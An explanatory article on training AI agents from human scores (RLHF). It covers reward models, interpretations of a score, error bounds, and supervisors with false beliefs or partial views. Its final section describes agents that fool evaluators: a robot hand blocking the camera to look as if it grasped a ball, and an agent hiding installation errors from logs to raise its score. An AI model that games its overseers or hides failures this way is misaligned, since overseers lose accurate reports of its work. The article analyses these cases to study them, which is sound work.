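# Direct supervision: training AI agents on human scores of their behaviour, and the limits of the supervisor's knowledge and foresight

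## What direct supervision is and what it takes for granted

Direct supervision is a way of training an AI agent without its designers having to define success in advance. A person, called the supervisor, watches the agent or reads a record of what it did, then scores its behaviour. Training changes the agent so that it earns higher scores. OpenAI used one version of this method to train ChatGPT, but the method is older than language models. Its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

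### The thermostat as a learner

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent. Its environment is everything it acts on, which here means the heater, the room and the physics of how one warms the other. The state is the current temperature. At each step the agent takes an action, switching the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The agent then receives a reward, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if it is not. The thermostat starts by flipping the switch at random, and over many runs it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its states and actions in order.

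Reward arrives step by step, but the agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

The standard way to write this down is as a Markov decision process, (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so T describes the rules of the environment. R(s, a) is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's actions influence what happens, but the agent cannot change T and usually does not know it at the start of training.

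One more quantity matters a great deal for human scores. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy π. For a policy that picks one action per state, it obeys a recursion, with the sum running over every possible next state s′:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π(s′))

Suppose the room gains one degree per step with the heater on and loses one with it off, the temperature is 65°F, and γ is 0.9. Switching the heater on earns a reward of 0 at 65, 66 and 67 degrees and then 1 at every step from 68 onwards, so its action value is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …, or 7.29. Leaving the heater off for one step before following the policy delays the first reward by two steps, so its action value is 5.90. Switching the heater on is therefore better, but the immediate reward is 0 either way, so an agent with γ = 0 would have no grounds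 for choosing between them.

### Putting a person where the reward was

Textbook problems specify R, but direct supervision replaces it with a judge. The agent, A, acts in its environment and produces a transcript τ. The supervisor, H, evaluates the transcript and returns a number r, say between 0 and 1. Training pushes A towards behaviour that maximises r. The idealised version assumes that H is smarter than A and makes good decisions itself. The remaining task is to design a scoring procedure under which A's best strategy is to make good decisions too. In the thermostat example, the supervisor could be an occupant with two buttons, plus and minus.

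The obvious alternative is a hand-written reward, for which a human must state in advance everything that matters, as a formula over things the machine can measure. This is easy for room temperature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is hard for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, because the formula has to run on the robot's sensor readings and a simple one often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) gives the classic case of a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dirt it collects and learns to dump the dirt and collect it again, a flaw in the reward that looks obvious only in hindsight.

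Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead. H does the task, and A learns to produce similar behaviour. So H must be able to do the task, which rules out steering a robot with ten arms (Carroll's example), and must do it in a way A can copy. A robot that is clumsier than a person should stack blocks slowly, but if it learns from a person who stacks quickly and almost never topples the tower, it will stack quickly too and topple the tower every time.

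Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers the reward function that H seems to be maximising and then trains A on that. This method needs H to act close to optimally, because the algorithm treats each choice as evidence of what H values. Even then, as Carroll notes, the demonstrations usually fit more than one reward function. If H always builds a perfect tower, the demonstrations don't show whether H would prefer a tall, shaky tower or a short, steady one.

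In direct supervision, H has to recognise good behaviour but, unlike in these two methods, need not be able to produce it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It notes exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, but suggests that the assumption holds again if the user asks for an explanation along with the answer.

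Another argument for preferring direct supervision to the two demonstration methods does not depend on scoring being easy. Inverse reinforcement learning produces a function that scores the agent's behaviour, which makes that function effectively a direct supervisor. It therefore has every difficulty of scoring, including the possibility that the agent has information about its own action that the scorer lacks. It also has a further difficulty, since demonstrations reveal little about situations the demonstrator never entered. Imitation requires scoring too, because something has to judge whether the copy is close enough to the original. On this view, a researcher may as well work on the scoring problem directly. The argument has a gap, because a learned reward function could apply to states of the world, as the agent models them, rather than to transcripts. That might avoid some of the difficulties,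 but it requires agents with an explicit world model of a suitable kind.

### What a score can look like

In the oldest form of direct supervision, a person presses a key while the agent acts. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted and played. Users could reward or punish Cobot with two commands, and a few of the community's playful verbs, such as hug and spank, counted as weaker signals. The software attached each signal to Cobot's current action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) investigates trainers' facial expressions as a source of reward that requires no key press.

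A supervisor can also rate the whole transcript at the end. Lambert's example is a five-point scale, from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to 5 for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. Comparisons are more common than ratings. Christiano and colleagues showed people two film clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call a tie or say they could not compare the two. For language models, the pair is usually two answers to the same prompt. Some projects offer five or eight grades of preference, but Lambert reports that training generally uses only which answer won.

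A long chain of reasoning can be scored in parts as well as a whole. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, where each trajectory has a single result, from process supervision, where every step is labelled valid or invalid. An intermediate scheme provides a label every k steps. In all three, the reader can see the complete text, but knowledge of which steps are correct is scarce because an expert or a formal verifier has to check them one at a time. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer costs the developer almost nothing, but it yields a single bit from a user who may have asked because they did not know the answer.

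Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, and they think the field has settled on too narrow a part of this range. They argue that pairwise comparison is a very limited way to tell an agent anything. Their example is a household robot learning where its new owners keep things, which people would more naturally teach by showing, correcting or commenting. They may well be right about robots in homes, but comparisons are quick to make, which matters a lot when training needs so many judgements.

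### How a few scores become many

An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can score in full. The usual remedy is a reward model, a learned function that predicts the supervisor's scores and supplies the reward when the supervisor is absent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot could learn to approximate that evaluation by asking "is the room clean?", and later by checking for visible dirt, which takes even less effort and is nearly as accurate.

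Christiano and colleagues built a system of this kind, with three processes running side by side. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the model predicts. Meanwhile the software picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The reward model, a neural network, then adjusts to fit all the comparisons collected so far. The fitting works by turning predicted rewards into a predicted choice. Let R₁ and R₂ be the model's predicted rewards, summed over each clip. Then

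P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. If the totals are 3 and 2, the formula gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen; equal totals give 50%. Training then reduces −log P for the choice the person made. Here that is 0.31 if they chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so surprising choices change the model more. Only the difference between totals matters, so the comparisons don't set a zero point for the reward. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

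People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the average comparison took them three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched conventional training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The agents learned substantially on most of the seven games from 5,500 comparisons, but on Qbert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. All the human-feedback results come from single runs, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The method clearly needs little human feedback, but this means that nearly all of the agent's training rests on the model's estimates for behaviour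 no person has looked at.

### From Cobot to language models

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* credits Isbell and colleagues with the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment, Cobot. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one signal for every twenty actions. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones. Researchers then turned to people who trained agents more deliberately. TAMER, from 2009, learned from human scores alone. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced a rival method called COACH, mentions earlier work that used human reward to shape the control of a prosthetic arm. The 2017 experiments with film clips applied the approach to deep neural networks. By Lambert's account, the first language-model version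 followed in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the method that ChatGPT used with slight changes. Since then, developers have shifted more and more of the judging from people to other language models.

That recipe is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) defines it broadly as learning from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained the model to answer questions, using about 10,000 examples written mainly by people. It then fitted a reward model to human preferences between answers, using 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, because a policy optimised too hard against an imperfect reward model ends up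 exploiting its errors. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times a measure of how far the new policy has drifted from the old one.

Lambert stresses that this is much simpler than the thermostat. The prompt is the state, and the entire answer counts as one action. No next state follows, so each response gets one score, with no later rewards to add up or discount (γ is 1). Longer conversations and tasks with many steps again involve successive states and rewards that add up over time.

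### What the supervisor has to know and foresee

The occupant with the two buttons might have radiators that take half an hour to warm up. When the agent switches the heater on at 65°F, an occupant who knows about the delay presses plus. An occupant who doesn't know about it sees the heater running in a room that stays cold and presses minus, so the agent learns to leave the heater off. Nothing else in the training corrects this, because the agent learns only from the scores. Direct supervision therefore assumes that the supervisor knows how the environment works, or knows something close to T, at least for the actions under review. Stipulating that H is smarter than A does not guarantee this knowledge, because a very intelligent occupant can still be wrong about how the heating works.

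The method also assumes that credit goes to the right actions even when their effects are delayed. The room may be pleasant at noon because of a switch the thermostat made at half past eleven, but the thermostat has acted many times since, and a press of the plus button at noon could reward any of those actions. Leike and colleagues argue that with reward modelling, the user only has to judge outcomes, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm works out which actions caused them. They add that this does not apply to every kind of feedback, since some kinds require the user to already know what near-optimal behaviour looks like.

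Direct supervision also depends on the outcome being visible in what the supervisor judges. Carroll notes that video clips have to be long enough to capture long-term goals, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that their agent failed on Qbert because the clips were short and confusing. A rater scores a chatbot's advice on a business plan months before anyone can tell whether the plan worked.

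## What a score has to mean, and what the supervisor must know to give it

When the thermostat switches the heater on at 65°F and the occupant presses plus, the software receives only the number +1. The designer of the training has to decide what that number measures. Researchers have interpreted it in four main ways, and each requires the supervisor to know different things.

### Four readings of one key press

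The score can be an immediate reward, R(s, a), or an action value, Q(s, a). At 65°F, the immediate reward is 0 whether or not the heater runs, but the action value is 7.29 for heating and 5.90 for leaving the heater off.

The score can be an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it keeps its current policy. If the agent already heats at 65°F, V is 7.29, so heating should score 0 and leaving the heater off should score −1.39. Or the score can be a label, "right" for heating and "wrong" for leaving the heater off.

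| Reading | What the supervisor judges | What the supervisor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | How good this step is | What they want, and what happened in this step |
| Action value | This step and everything after it | Also how the environment responds, and how the agent will act later |
| Advantage | Whether this step beats the agent's usual behaviour | Also what the agent's usual behaviour is |
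| Label | Whether another action would have been better | Which action is best, though not by how much |

A supervisor who doesn't know how the environment responds to actions can give a score only if the score means an immediate reward. The agent then has to look ahead itself, by learning what its actions lead to and adding up the rewards. Under the other three readings, the supervisor looks ahead and the agent acts on the result.

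The terms used to describe an algorithm can obscure whether it treats a score as an immediate reward or as a judgement of an action's long-term value. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe TAMER as assuming that the trainer has an internal reward function, which gives each action −1, 0 or +1. But a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted score and ignores later scores. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that this makes its model of human reward an action-value function as well. The trainer has to "micromanage" the agent, because any consequence the trainer leaves out of the score has no effect on what the agent does. Trainers seem to include consequences anyway. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), on teaching robots to handle objects, describes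 human scores as reflecting each action's long-term effects, which the teacher judges from prior knowledge of the task.

Knowing what an action will lead to is different from being skilled at the task. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, in which the trainers also performed the task and the trained agent outperformed them.

A supervisor needs to know the most when scores are meant as advantages. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced COACH, notes that trainers could give exact advantages only if they could "peer inside" the learner and see its policy. In practice, they estimate the policy from the agent's actions. People's scores do seem to resemble advantages in some respects, which is the argument for building an algorithm around advantages.

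An agent can learn the wrong behaviour when the supervisor means one thing by a judgement and the algorithm assumes another. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a small example with two states, good and bad. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving to the bad state gives zero. In the bad state, every action gives a reward of −1. A supervisor who compares immediate rewards will correctly prefer moving to staying when the agent is in the good state. An algorithm that treats these preferences as comparisons of advantages will rate moving as better overall, so the agent will move to the bad state.

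The COACH researchers produced a different kind of mismatch on a real robot. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with synthetic scores, whether such algorithms converged depended critically on whether the scores meant what the algorithm assumed they meant.

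### Two routes for a delivery robot

A robot has to deliver a box, which is worth +10. The long route costs 4 in time and energy and always works. The short route costs 2, but it crosses a floor that may be wet, and with probability p the robot slips and drops the box. A dropped box counts as −10, with no delivery. The expected return of each route is

long: 10 − 4 = 6

short: (1 − p) · 10 + p · (−10) − 2 = 8 − 20p

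Suppose the floor is wet and p is 0.3. The short route is then worth 2, and the robot should take the long one. A supervisor who thinks the floor is dry takes p to be 0, values the short route at 8 and approves it. If the robot learns from that approval, it gives up an average of 4 points per delivery. The supervisor wants exactly what the robot's owner wants and calculates correctly, and is wrong only about the floor.

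A supervisor who gives immediate rewards can know just as little about the floor without doing this damage. They score the time spent on each route, then give +10 when a box arrives and −10 when one breaks. The robot learns for itself how often it slips. A robot that learns p by trying the short route twenty times will drop about six boxes. But if the floor later dries and p falls to 0.02, the short route is worth 7.6, and a robot that keeps its own estimate of p can switch routes without new scores. Knox and Stone list this as an advantage of agents that plan far ahead with simple rewards for reaching a goal. If something blocks the best path, the goal stays the same and the agent can look for another path, possibly one its trainer did not know.

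To label a route in advance, a supervisor only needs to know whether p is above 0.1, the value at which the two routes are equally good (8 − 20p = 6). A supervisor who guesses 0.15 and one who guesses 0.9 will both choose the long route. This makes labels the least demanding of the three readings that involve foresight. They still require the supervisor to know which action is best, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists knowledge of a near-optimal policy as a condition for methods that shape the agent's policy directly. Labels also carry less information. The short route is only 0.2 points worse than the long one at p = 0.11 and 16 points worse at p = 0.9, but it is labelled "wrong" in both cases.

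To score an advantage, the supervisor also needs to know what the robot does now. Suppose there is a third option, leaving the box where it is, which is worth 0. If the robot currently never moves the box, the short route should get +2 and the long route +6, because both are improvements. Once the robot has learned to take the long route every time, the short route should get −4 and the long route 0. The supervisor's view of the routes is the same throughout, but an observer who expected each action to have a fixed score would think the supervisor had changed their mind.

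Small misjudgements of probability can flip the supervisor's choice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) models people who treat the world as more predictable than it is by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling, which makes likely outcomes seem even more likely. For the wet floor, n = 2 turns a true p of 0.3 into a believed 0.16, and the supervisor still picks the long route. With n = 3 the believed p is 0.07, and the supervisor picks the short one. The paper also proves that when people give demonstrations, and their choices change gradually as their estimates of value change, a wrong model of the environment shifts their policy by an amount that grows at most linearly with the size of the error. This result does not cover a supervisor who always approves whichever route looks better, because that supervisor's choice switches abruptly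 when the believed p crosses 0.1.

### How much wrong scores can cost

An agent that makes many choices can lose much more than the delivery robot, which makes only one. The standard limit on this loss comes from *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994). Singh and Yee were concerned with errors made by function approximators such as neural networks, but their proof holds for errors from any source, including a person.

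Write Q\*(s, a) for the true action value when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose that every score lies within ε of Q\*, and that the agent always takes the action with the highest score. In some state the best action is a, but the agent takes b. It does this only if b's score is at least as high as a's. At worst the supervisor has overrated b by ε and underrated a by ε, so the true gap is limited:

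Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b) ≤ 2ε

That would be the whole loss if the agent behaved perfectly from then on. It won't, because it follows the same flawed scores at the next step, where it can again lose as much as before, discounted by γ. Let L be the largest loss from any starting state. Then

L ≤ 2ε + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 1, the agent can lose up to 20 when γ = 0.9 and up to 200 when γ = 0.99. The loss can reach this limit when the agent faces the same two actions at every step and one pays exactly 2ε more than the other. If the supervisor underrates the better action by ε and overrates the worse one by ε, the scores tie. An agent that breaks ties the wrong way then loses 2ε at every step forever, which adds up to exactly 2ε / (1 − γ).

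Immediate rewards lead to a formula of the same form, by a slightly different argument. Suppose now that each reward score is within ε of the true reward, and that the agent knows how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest total score. For any policy, the total score differs from the true return by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

The total scores may therefore understate the value of the truly best policy by up to ε / (1 − γ) and overstate the value of the policy the agent picks by up to the same amount. The agent's pick scored at least as high as the truly best policy, so the true gap between them is at most 2ε / (1 − γ).

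The formulas match, but a small ε is much harder to achieve with action values. For an immediate reward, ε covers only mistakes about how good one step was. The supervisor who thinks the floor is dry can watch a box break, score it −10 and have an ε of 0. But their action value for the short route is off by 6, because it depends on what they believe about the floor.

The gap widens when consequences extend further into the future. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks down, with a 1% chance of breaking down after each step. With γ = 0.9, keeping it running is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 · 0.99), or about 9.2. A supervisor who overlooks breakdowns values it at 10, an error of 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the true value is about 50 and the supervisor's value is 100. In both cases, the supervisor would have given correct immediate rewards.

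A general bound shows the same effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the supervisor's beliefs put at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states, the error in their action values can be as large as γδ / (1 − γ)². The denominator is squared because the supervisor can be wrong about every future step, and each mistake affects the value of every step after it.

This comparison makes immediate rewards look somewhat better than they are, because it assumes the agent has a correct model of the environment. A robot with a wrong estimate of p will choose badly however well its supervisor scores broken boxes. But the robot collects evidence about the floor on every trip, while a supervisor who scores routes from an office may never hear how the deliveries ended.

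### Labels, and the difference between a slip and a mistake

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) worked out what an agent should conclude from labels that are sometimes wrong. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each label as evidence about whether an action is the right one in that state. Its one parameter, the consistency C, is the probability that a label is correct. Labels are always correct at C = 1 and carry no information at C = 0.5.

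Start with no opinion, so that an action is as likely to be right as wrong. If the action is right, each approval has probability C and each disapproval 1 − C. If it is wrong, these swap. Every approval therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C), and every disapproval divides them by the same factor. Only the difference matters. With Δ more approvals than disapprovals,

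P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. One more approval brings it to 0.98. With C = 0.55, the agent needs a surplus of 14 approvals to be as confident as it is with a surplus of two at C = 0.8. The agent learns more slowly from poor labels, but it will eventually become sure of the right action as long as C is above 0.5 and the labels keep coming.

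Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid. A person marked the best action in every state, and a simulated teacher gave out those labels with a chosen frequency and consistency. The agent learned from the game's points as well as the labels. With correct feedback on every action, Advise improved on learning from points alone by 0.77 of the maximum score in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Converting the labels into extra reward instead gave improvements of 0.54 and 0.11. With feedback on half the actions and a consistency (C) of 0.8, Advise was still the best of four methods in Frogger but did worse than two of the others in Pac-Man.

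An agent won't normally know C, so the researchers also gave Advise wrong estimates of it while the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, Advise wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overconfidence can leave the agent stuck with a poor policy when labels are rare.

These experiments could not test a teacher with a false belief. Griffith and colleagues assume that the human knows the right answer and that noise corrupts it on the way to the agent, as when a finger hits the wrong key. The supervisor who wrongly believes the floor is dry does not fit this assumption. Suppose they hit the wrong key 20% of the time, so that C = 0.8 seems to describe them fairly. In ten trips along the short route, they will typically approve eight and disapprove two. Δ is then 6, and the formula gives odds of 4,096 to 1 that the short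 route is right. After twenty trips, with Δ at 12, the odds are almost 17 million to 1.

More feedback makes the agent more confident in the wrong action, because the formula treats the repeated labels as independent evidence when they all come from the same belief. The supervisor's true consistency on this floor is 0.2, because they agree with the truth only when they enter a label by mistake. An agent that knew this could put 0.2 into the formula and correctly read the approvals as evidence against the short route, but it would already have to know where its supervisor is mistaken.

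Advise has some protection that pure direct supervision lacks, because it multiplies the probabilities it gets from labels by those it gets from the game's points. After ten trips, though, the robot's own experience would have to favour the long route by more than 4,096 to 1 to outweigh the labels.

Estimating the supervisor's reliability from data helps with noise, but it may not correct for consistent mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studied a parameter similar to C, usually written β, that sets how reliably a person picks the option they value more. The researchers simulated people with various biases, including false beliefs about what actions lead to, and fitted β to each. Fitting β was useful on the whole but, as one would expect, could not always capture systematically biased behaviour, because one number can describe how often a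 person errs but not that they always err about wet floors.

### Separating what the supervisor wants from what the supervisor believes

The supervisor and the robot's owner agree about boxes and disagree only about the floor. The supervisor's mistaken belief about the floor would do no harm if training could extract the goal from the scores and discard the belief.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) tried this with demonstrations. Its simulated users moved through a grid world with mixed-up beliefs about what each action did, so their behaviour looked senseless to anyone who assumed they understood the controls. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards. The paper's algorithm recovered accurate rewards by first estimating the users' beliefs about the controls, then using those beliefs to interpret the demonstrations.

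Marklund and Van Roy address the same problem for comparisons between clips. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that people choose between clips based on the immediate rewards inside each one. Marklund and Van Roy object that people also care about where a clip ends. Someone who wants only to win at chess will tend to prefer a clip in which their side captures the opponent's queen, because they expect it to lead to a win. A model that counts only the rewards inside the clip can end up treating the capture as the goal.

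Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds one term for the clip's final state:

clip score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(final state)

Here V is the supervisor's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Training fits the rewards and V together, then keeps only the rewards. For the delivery robot, the supervisor's optimism about the short route would end up in V, and the rewards would still be +10 for a delivered box and −10 for a broken one. The robot could then plan with its own estimate of p.

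The advantage reading can't do this, because it assumes the supervisor's beliefs are correct. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right, so the person prefers the clip in which it heads left. An agent that knows the edge is a dead end, and assumes the person knows this too, can explain the preference only by supposing that something valuable is on the left.

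They tested the bootstrapped return on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed that it could pass through walls and come out on the other side. Fitting the model to either person's choices recovered the same rewards. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was even slower when expectations about the future weighed more heavily in the choices. Showing only pairs of clips that end in the same state helped a lot, because V is then the same for both clips and cancels out.

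These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the simulated people chose according to the same formula that the algorithm was fitting, and real supervisors may not. The accompanying theorem also assumes that the person imagines the future unfolding by one fixed pattern, in which the effects of any clip eventually fade. That may not hold where two actions have permanently different results. Discarding the supervisor's beliefs helps only if the agent's own beliefs are better, so a robot that has never crossed the wet floor would gain little from it.

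## When the supervisor sees less than the agent does

The supervisor who wrongly thinks the floor is dry still sees which route the robot takes. But in many tasks, the supervisor also misses part of what the agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down don't see the online content the model drew on. An agent can then earn a high score for behaviour that the supervisor would have rejected if they had seen all of it.

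### Copying one picture and checking a million

Suppose that A, the agent, has to draw an original picture, and H, the supervisor, scores the result. A copies an existing picture and changes a few details, so it has to look at only one source. Even if H were more intelligent, H would not know which picture A had looked at, and would have to compare the drawing with every picture A might have copied to be sure it was original. At one second per comparison, a million pictures would take eleven and a half days. Search software could speed this up, but only if its database contains the source and the software still recognises it after the changes.

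The example illustrates a general condition. Direct supervision works if H knows everything that A knows about how good an action is. Any evidence of a flaw that A has, H then has too, and H has already lowered the score because of it. If H scores each action at the quality they expect it to have, then

E[score | what A knows] = E[true quality | what A knows]

The action with the highest expected score is therefore also the best one, as far as A can tell.

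The condition is hard to meet because A has just computed the action, and that computation is evidence about the action that H may not have. Suppose a polished original has a quality of 1, a copy has a quality of 0, and the best original A can draw has a quality of 0.7. H believes 2% of polished pictures are copies but can't tell which ones, so H gives every polished picture a score of 0.98. Given what A knows, the copy has a quality of 0 but an expected score of 0.98, so training will favour copying over drawing the 0.7 original.

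### Showing how the action came about

An obvious reply is transparency, or letting H see how A arrived at the action. This is sometimes easy. Many neural networks have an attention mechanism, which sets how much each part of the input counts, so a developer could show H which painting A attended to while drawing. It is much harder if A memorised the painting during training, because the copy then comes from the network's numerical weights, where nobody can simply look up a painting.

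For these cases, A could learn to explain its pictures, for example by listing the training images that most resemble the new one. Training would reward the explanations that help H most. Good explanations might also protect H against actions that exploit a bias or blind spot, since H could allow for a trick that A had described.

But A would then have two conflicting objectives: earning high scores and pointing out whatever would lower them. In the example, admitting the copy cuts the score from 0.98 to 0. A developer could add a bonus for the admission, but it would have to exceed 0.98 to make admitting worthwhile. A would then earn more by copying and confessing than the 0.7 it gets for an original drawing. Giving the same bonus for a statement that the picture is original wouldn't help, because H can't check the statement, so a false one would earn 0.98 plus the bonus. Training A to meet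 both objectives well would need a new method.

Explanations that A learns to give also let it exploit H's weaknesses, because H has to judge them as well as the picture. A tool that reads A's computation directly would not depend on A's own account, but it would lose its value if training also rewarded A for getting past it.

### A hand in front of the camera

A simple version of the problem appeared in early work on learning from comparisons. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the same case with a simulated hand and a ball, and says that evaluators watching the video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball.

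A video image is flat, so a robot hand between the camera and a ball can look as if it is holding the ball. Grasping the ball takes precise control, so a robot that tries out movements will probably come across the one rough movement that blocks the view much sooner. The evaluators' approval then makes that movement more common. The robot need not intend anything, or even represent the camera, for this to happen, although OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators".

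The evaluators knew what grasping was and wanted the robot to do it. They only lacked information about depth, which a second camera at the side would have given them. The copied picture is a harder case because no camera angle would show where it was copied from.

### When a log file stands in for the run

Lang and colleagues worked out what training does in such cases. Let s be everything that happens in a run, and G(s) its true return. The supervisor sees only an observation O(s), such as a video or a log file. From this they form a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability they give to each run s′ that could have produced the observation. Their judgement then reflects the return they expect:

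G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Standard RLHF assumes that the supervisor saw s, so it treats these expectations as true returns. With unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, and trains the agent to maximise it. Two runs that produce the same observation get the same value, however different the runs are.

In the paper's main example, an agent sets up software on a computer while the supervisor reads the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had stopped there. We assume that a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead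 of 5, because the supervisor dislikes hidden errors.

Suppose that the installation works half the time. A supervisor who sees only the driver in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped and that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the supervisor values this log at −2. A visible failure gets −4. When the installation fails, hiding the error therefore raises the score by 2 points and lowers the true return by 1. The averages are:

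| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | Return as the supervisor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy in the last row. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a run's overestimate as G_obs − G when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimate and average G_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the average G_obs from 3.5 to 4.5.

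### Paying to look good

A distrustful supervisor creates a different problem. In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation earns 5 points and a failed one loses 1. Failures always appear in the log, but successes appear only if the agent turns on detailed logging. The supervisor doesn't want to read the details, so turning on detailed logging loses 1 point.

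Suppose again that the installation works half the time. A supervisor who sees only Python in the log has to guess whether the agent skipped NumPy or installed it silently. The table leaves out the points for Python, which are the same in every row.

| After installing Python, the agent | True return | As seen by a supervisor who gives silent success a 10% chance | As seen by one who gives it a 90% chance |
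|---|---|---|---|
| skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs it silently | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs it with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful supervisor trains the agent to use detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but lowers the true return. This is an example of overjustification, in which a policy's average underestimate and true return are both lower than the reference policy's. An underestimate is G − G_obs where that is positive. Here the average underestimate falls from 2.25 to 0, and the true return falls from 2 to 1.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly hour with an advisor going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

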